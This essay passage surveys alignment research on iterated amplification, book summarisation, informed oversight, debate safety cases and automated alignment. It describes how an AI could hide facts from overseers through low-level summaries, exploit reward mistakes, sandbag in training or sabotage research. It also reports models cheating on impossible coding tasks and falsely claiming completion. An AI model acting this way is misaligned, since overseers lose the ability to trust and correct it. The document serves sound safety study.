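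The setup removed most of the ways the scheme might go wrong. H always received the correct answer to basic questions, such as where a single shuffle sends one item, so the lowest level of the chain couldn't fail. Christiano and colleagues also chose the training questions so that every sub-question a group might ask was reasonably likely to come up in training. In a real chain, the system's designer would have to find a suitable mix of training questions without knowing the later questions.

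Ought, the non-profit that Christiano had singled out in 2017, studied whether people can divide real questions, which a hand-written program can't test. In some of its experiments, people worked on a programming problem in short shifts, and each could see only what earlier workers had left. These experiments involved no AI whose alignment could change, and they left open the question of whether people can divide real questions. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) cited Ought's work and noted that nobody yet knew how far people can divide natural tasks. By then, according to Christiano, Ought was working on turning language models into useful tools.

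Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI that Christiano helped to manage, ran a much larger test, in which a model learned to summarise whole novels. They used versions of GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time. The process had five steps:

1. A fixed rule cut each book into passages short enough for the model.
2. People wrote summaries of some passages, and the model learned to imitate them.
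3. People compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred.
4. The researchers joined the summaries of neighbouring passages into a new text, and people wrote and compared summaries of that.
5. The process continued upwards until one summary covered the whole book.

Each summary was 5 to 10 times shorter than its source. At a tenfold reduction each time, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. People could judge each summary quickly without reading the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

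Wu and colleagues evaluated the result on 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were still significantly better on average.

Errors built up from one level of summary to the next. If each of three levels kept an important detail 80 per cent of the time, for example, only about half of such details would reach the final summary. The summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single level and often read like lists of events.

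Some mistakes came from dividing the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a mystery novel may also be lost at the lowest level, because nothing in its passage shows that it will matter later. Wu and colleagues warned that dividing tasks "could be fundamentally limiting".

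More training on the upper levels didn't help either. A model trained only on the opening of each book, typically 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them, did about as well as a model trained on whole books. The last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it, possibly because each model trained on summaries that an earlier model had written but then had to work from its own.

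Neither OpenAI experiment tested the subproblems that worried critics most:

| Subproblem | Toy problems, 2018 | Book summaries, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing hard questions | A program divided them | A fixed rule cut the text by length |
| Informed oversight | The model copied answers, so nobody had to judge its work | People compared each summary only with the text the model had just read |
| Adversarial inputs | None | None |
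| Worst-case behaviour | Average accuracy on similar questions | Average ratings on ordinary books |
| Distillation | Successful, in a model with no motives to preserve | No single model learned to turn a whole book into a summary |

The second row matters most for the book experiment. A person who compares a chapter summary with section summaries can't notice what the section summaries left out. This did little harm, because the model had no reason to hide anything. But an AI that wanted to keep a fact from its overseers could have left it out of the lowest-level summaries, and the people checking each later level would have approved summaries that looked honest.

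### Knowledge that doesn't divide

The book experiment suggested that some tasks divide badly. In the same year, Christiano gave a more basic reason why dividing tasks isn't enough. He told Filan, the host of AXRP, that amplification, debate and similar schemes share an upper bound on what an AI can learn to do. Under these schemes, developers train each AI only while people and their assistants are at least as smart as it is, so even the hardest thing it can do must be divisible into smaller and smaller pieces until a person can do each one unaided.

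His counterexample was the height of the Eiffel Tower, which nobody can work out by splitting the question into simpler ones. Somebody has to go and look. A neural network learns vast numbers of such facts during training. A large enough team could in principle read all the training data and draw its own conclusions, but, as in his story about the AI that learns from videos, a group of copies of the finished AI can't repeat that learning.

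In response, Christiano proposed searching for a reference manual while dividing the work. Training would adjust the text of the manual instead of the weights of a network. Developers would give each version to people, tell them to trust it, and measure how well they did the task the network would have been trained on, such as predicting the next word of a web page. The developers would keep the version that led to the best predictions. People could then use it to answer harder questions, dividing the work as before. This method is called imitative generalization, and he had hoped it would repair iterated amplification.

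He already knew that a text manual wouldn't be enough. A manual long enough to hold what a billion-parameter network contains would be far harder to search for than the network itself. People might not be able to use it anyway, if it described atoms and their questions were about people.

Research has clarified this subproblem more than any other. In 2018 Christiano and his critics argued about whether people could divide questions finely enough. By 2021 he could say exactly what division leaves out, and he was now asking how to put a network's knowledge into a form that people can use.

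### New names for old subproblems

The other subproblems had different fates:

| Subproblem | What happened to it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Security amplification | Almost disappeared from discussion | Whether division makes attacks harder to find |
| Reliability amplification | Returned as the problem of linked errors in AI research | How to combine evidence from copies that may be wrong together |
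| Informed oversight | Became part of "scalable oversight" and of research on eliciting latent knowledge | How to train on a signal whose mistakes the AI can predict |
| Worst-case guarantee | Split into cases with low and high stakes | How to prevent a single very rare catastrophe |
| Corrigibility | Gave way to a more modest aim, an AI that isn't trying to do harm | How to recognise what an AI is trying to do |
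| Base case | Remained an assumption | How to confirm that the first AI isn't deceiving its developers |

Discussion of security amplification faded, though nobody had proved that it fails or tested it decisively. One forum reader, who had found only one passing reference to either security amplification or meta-execution in three years, asked whether people no longer considered the problem important or had no new ideas. Someone in the thread suggested that both amounted to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole. Yudkowsky had made the same objection in 2018. Research on defending models against adversarial attacks has grown enormously, but it has mostly ignored whether dividing the work defends them.

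Informed oversight has lasted better. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) includes the problem in different notation. Let R be the reward that developers can measure and R* the reward they would give if they knew the truth. A model that can predict the difference, R − R*, can learn to exploit it. This can happen when Arbital's condition for informed oversight is not met.

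Anthropic compares the model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. If a test has 100 questions and the teacher's answer key is wrong on five, a student who answers every question correctly scores 95, while one who works out the teacher's mistakes and repeats them scores 100. Training on the scores favours the second student, although both know the right answers.

One direction Anthropic suggests is to use AI assistants trained on R to produce a better signal, R′, then repeat the process to get R″ and so on. Anthropic calls this "recursive oversight", which is amplification described in terms of rewards. Other directions don't need a stronger overseer. Researchers could look for signs inside a model that it is being honest, or study when a strong model learns more than its weak teacher knows. Developers could also assume that a model may be misaligned and surround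 it with safeguards it can't defeat, an approach called AI control. Control could make a system safe enough to use for some purposes, but it works around the subproblem of faithful copying without solving it.

Christiano also lowered one of his own demands. He told Filan that most of his research was aimed at systems that aren't trying to do the wrong thing, which is easier than building systems that are trying to do the right thing. He would even accept a system with no intentions at all. The lower demand avoids the question of whether corrigibility has a simple core that an AI can learn, but developers still need a way to recognise harmful intentions.

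Christiano also changed how he divided the remaining work. Many researchers separate outer alignment from inner alignment, but he preferred to separate low-stakes decisions from high-stakes ones. If no single decision can do much damage and the reward is good, developers can keep retraining the AI and correct its mistakes as they appear. The other half of the problem is an AI that can do irreparable harm before anyone reacts. His example was a system that works well but chooses to kill everyone in one out of every quadrillion decisions. If a billion copies each made a million decisions, we would expect this to happen once.

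He preferred this split because whether a decision can do great damage depends on the world outside the AI, whereas "the AI adopts whatever objective we train it on" is an assumption about the AI itself. He said he was "really scared" of subproblems that assume some part of the algorithm works, because researchers tend to push an inordinate amount of the difficulty into that part. Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had accused him of doing something very similar with iterated amplification.

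For high-stakes decisions, Christiano still relied mainly on searching for failures before they happen. He suggested letting the searcher change the numbers inside a network directly, which is another way around inputs that nobody can construct. But almost any action is right in some situation, and the searcher may not know which situation the altered network is responding to. The searcher therefore can't always tell whether the network's action is a catastrophe or a sensible response.

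By December 2022, Christiano had narrowed the ways supervision might fail to two. In his outline, developers check a random sample of an AI's decisions with the help of AI assistants. If the checks are good enough that every action the AI knows to be bad would get a low reward, training should favour an AI that tries to act well. The plan fails if the checks aren't good enough. It also fails if training produces an AI that behaves well only to keep its own aims intact until it can act on them. The assistants help only with the first problem, by improving the checks.

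The other person in that discussion objected that an AI might learn to plan years ahead while its supervisors had experience only with one-day plans. Christiano asked what would teach the planner this skill without also teaching the supervisor. In his version, the planner and supervisor are parts of one network and learn from the same events, so he expected them to improve together. He worried more that the planner would know something the supervisor didn't use in its answers, which is the informed oversight problem in almost the same form as in 2016.

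### A safety argument with its gaps marked

Debate went through a similar process. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and it then ran into the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, set out what else it would need.

They did this by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument rests on four claims:

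1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some dishonest answers.

Each claim depends on unfinished research, and the researchers said the sketch would be convincing only if others solved a list of open problems. The first claim needs some guarantee that the agent tried a wide enough range of strategies in training, since an agent could hide an ability by never using it. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second claim. For the third, the researchers proposed to keep training the agent after its release.

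The last claim replaces Christiano's demand for an AI that never behaves catastrophically. An agent that is dishonest in one answer out of a thousand may be acceptable if sabotaging a project would take hundreds of false results, but not if one would be enough. The sketch therefore covers low-stakes work and leaves high-stakes decisions to some other method.

This is a better breakdown of the problem than Christiano had in 2018. Each unsolved problem supports a specific part of the argument, so a critic can see which conclusion fails if that problem can't be solved. The claims are also meant to be sufficient together, whereas Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's subproblems were. But these improvements depend on narrowing the goal to one kind of agent and one kind of harm, and the second claim still contains most of the original difficulty of overseeing an AI that knows more than its judges.

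### AI systems that do alignment research

Many researchers now hope that AI systems will solve these problems themselves. Christiano expected this to happen eventually. In 2021 he told Filan that the question was how late in the process AIs would take over the work, and that existing methods might well keep working until then if a competent and careful team used them.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving wrote with three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, describes the plan as a chain. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, developers release Agent N+1, which joins the team that studies Agent N+2. People do less of the research at each step.

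The chain has the same structure as Christiano's induction and needs the same kind of starting point, an Agent 0 that isn't scheming. It also needs the stronger property Armstrong had asked Christiano about. If Agent N+1 will also do alignment research, its evaluators have to judge whether people could check that research well enough to repeat the process. Otherwise the chain might produce one safe agent and then stop.

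The chain can break in several ways. A scheming agent could sabotage the research. The team could also fail to find a way to align the next agent, but then it would know it had failed. Irving and his colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which no agent is scheming but the research contains serious mistakes that nobody notices.

They trace these mistakes to what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one is often such a task, whereas proving a theorem isn't, because somebody can check the proof. Alignment research involves many such decisions, because developers can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves.

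Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement, but they usually have time to correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If alignment researchers wrongly conclude that an AI is safe, releasing it could cause a catastrophe before anybody finds the error.

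Studies that are each carried out correctly can still lead to a false conclusion when taken together. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a scheming agent. If their errors are independent, the agent has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing all ten. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the studies detect nothing. The agent's chance of passing all ten rises to about 10 per cent. Christiano's method of voting among copies has the same weakness.

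Current agents already fail to report mistakes they make on difficult work. According to their developers, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of attempts. People can usually catch these errors today, but they may find it harder when agents do work that nobody can readily test.

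### What automated researchers can optimise

AI agents do best at alignment research when they have a number to improve. One example is "performance gap recovered", a measure that people devised for studying whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2. The measure is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

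where each term is a score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 81 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 21 of a possible 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap.

AI agents have already worked on improving alignment measures that people designed. Researchers can easily check the results because they have the correct answers, which they keep from the student. In the situation that matters for alignment, nobody has the correct answers, so nobody can calculate the ceiling or the student's true score. A method that recovers the whole gap in the experiment may work because of something specific to that test. Somebody still has to judge whether it will carry over to a much more capable AI, and the agents can't yet do that kind of fuzzy task reliably.

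The danger grows if agents also start to invent the measures. A flaw that people find hard to spot in a measure would affect every later study that tried to improve that measure.

One option Irving and his colleagues consider for fuzzy tasks is to train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing tests for honesty, and then design a new one. But this approach can do no better than the existing tests, and nobody can measure whether the skill carried over unless they can grade the new test.

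The alternative is to use debate or iterated amplification to divide the hard task into easier ones, but this brings back the old subproblems. For example, a group might divide the question "Is Agent N+1 scheming?" until one piece is how relevant a particular experiment is, and expert judges may still disagree about that. Division helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole question, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

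The group then has to combine the answers, and existing schemes are designed as if this were simple. In debate, for instance, a claim follows logically from smaller claims. But the answers here are probabilities with correlated errors, and no scheme has a satisfactory way to combine them. In 2018 Christiano asked whether a group can safely put its pieces together, and the newer work gives one precise reason why it may not be able to.

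Researchers can study this without a dangerous AI. They can use questions that only experts can grade, then test whether an AI helps non-experts reach the right answer. Christiano recommended this kind of experiment in 2021. They can also give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training ended, or hide errors in a set of papers and see whether a second team finds them.

### Whether the old charge still applies

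Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that Christiano's scheme needed a trustworthy powerful AI in order to build one. Automated alignment research has part of the same problem. Developers want agents to judge whether a new AI is safe, but they must first train the agents to make that judgement reliably, and it is one of the hardest in the project.

As in iterated amplification, though, each agent only has to judge a slightly more capable successor, and people can still check much of the successor's work in the early rounds.

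Christiano addressed a related argument in the December 2022 discussion, where his opponent feared that an AI would build, or become part of, a larger system that nobody could align. Christiano called this a "buck-passing" problem. If each AI is hard to align only because it will have to align the next one, then nobody has yet explained why any of them is hard to align. The argument needs a step that is difficult in itself.

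The 2026 analysis identifies such a step: weighing evidence that nobody can check directly and whose errors may be linked. This problem is narrower than aligning a superintelligence, and researchers can practise on questions whose answers they know. They don't yet have a method that works on those questions, and if they find one, they will still have to judge whether it works when no expert knows the answer.
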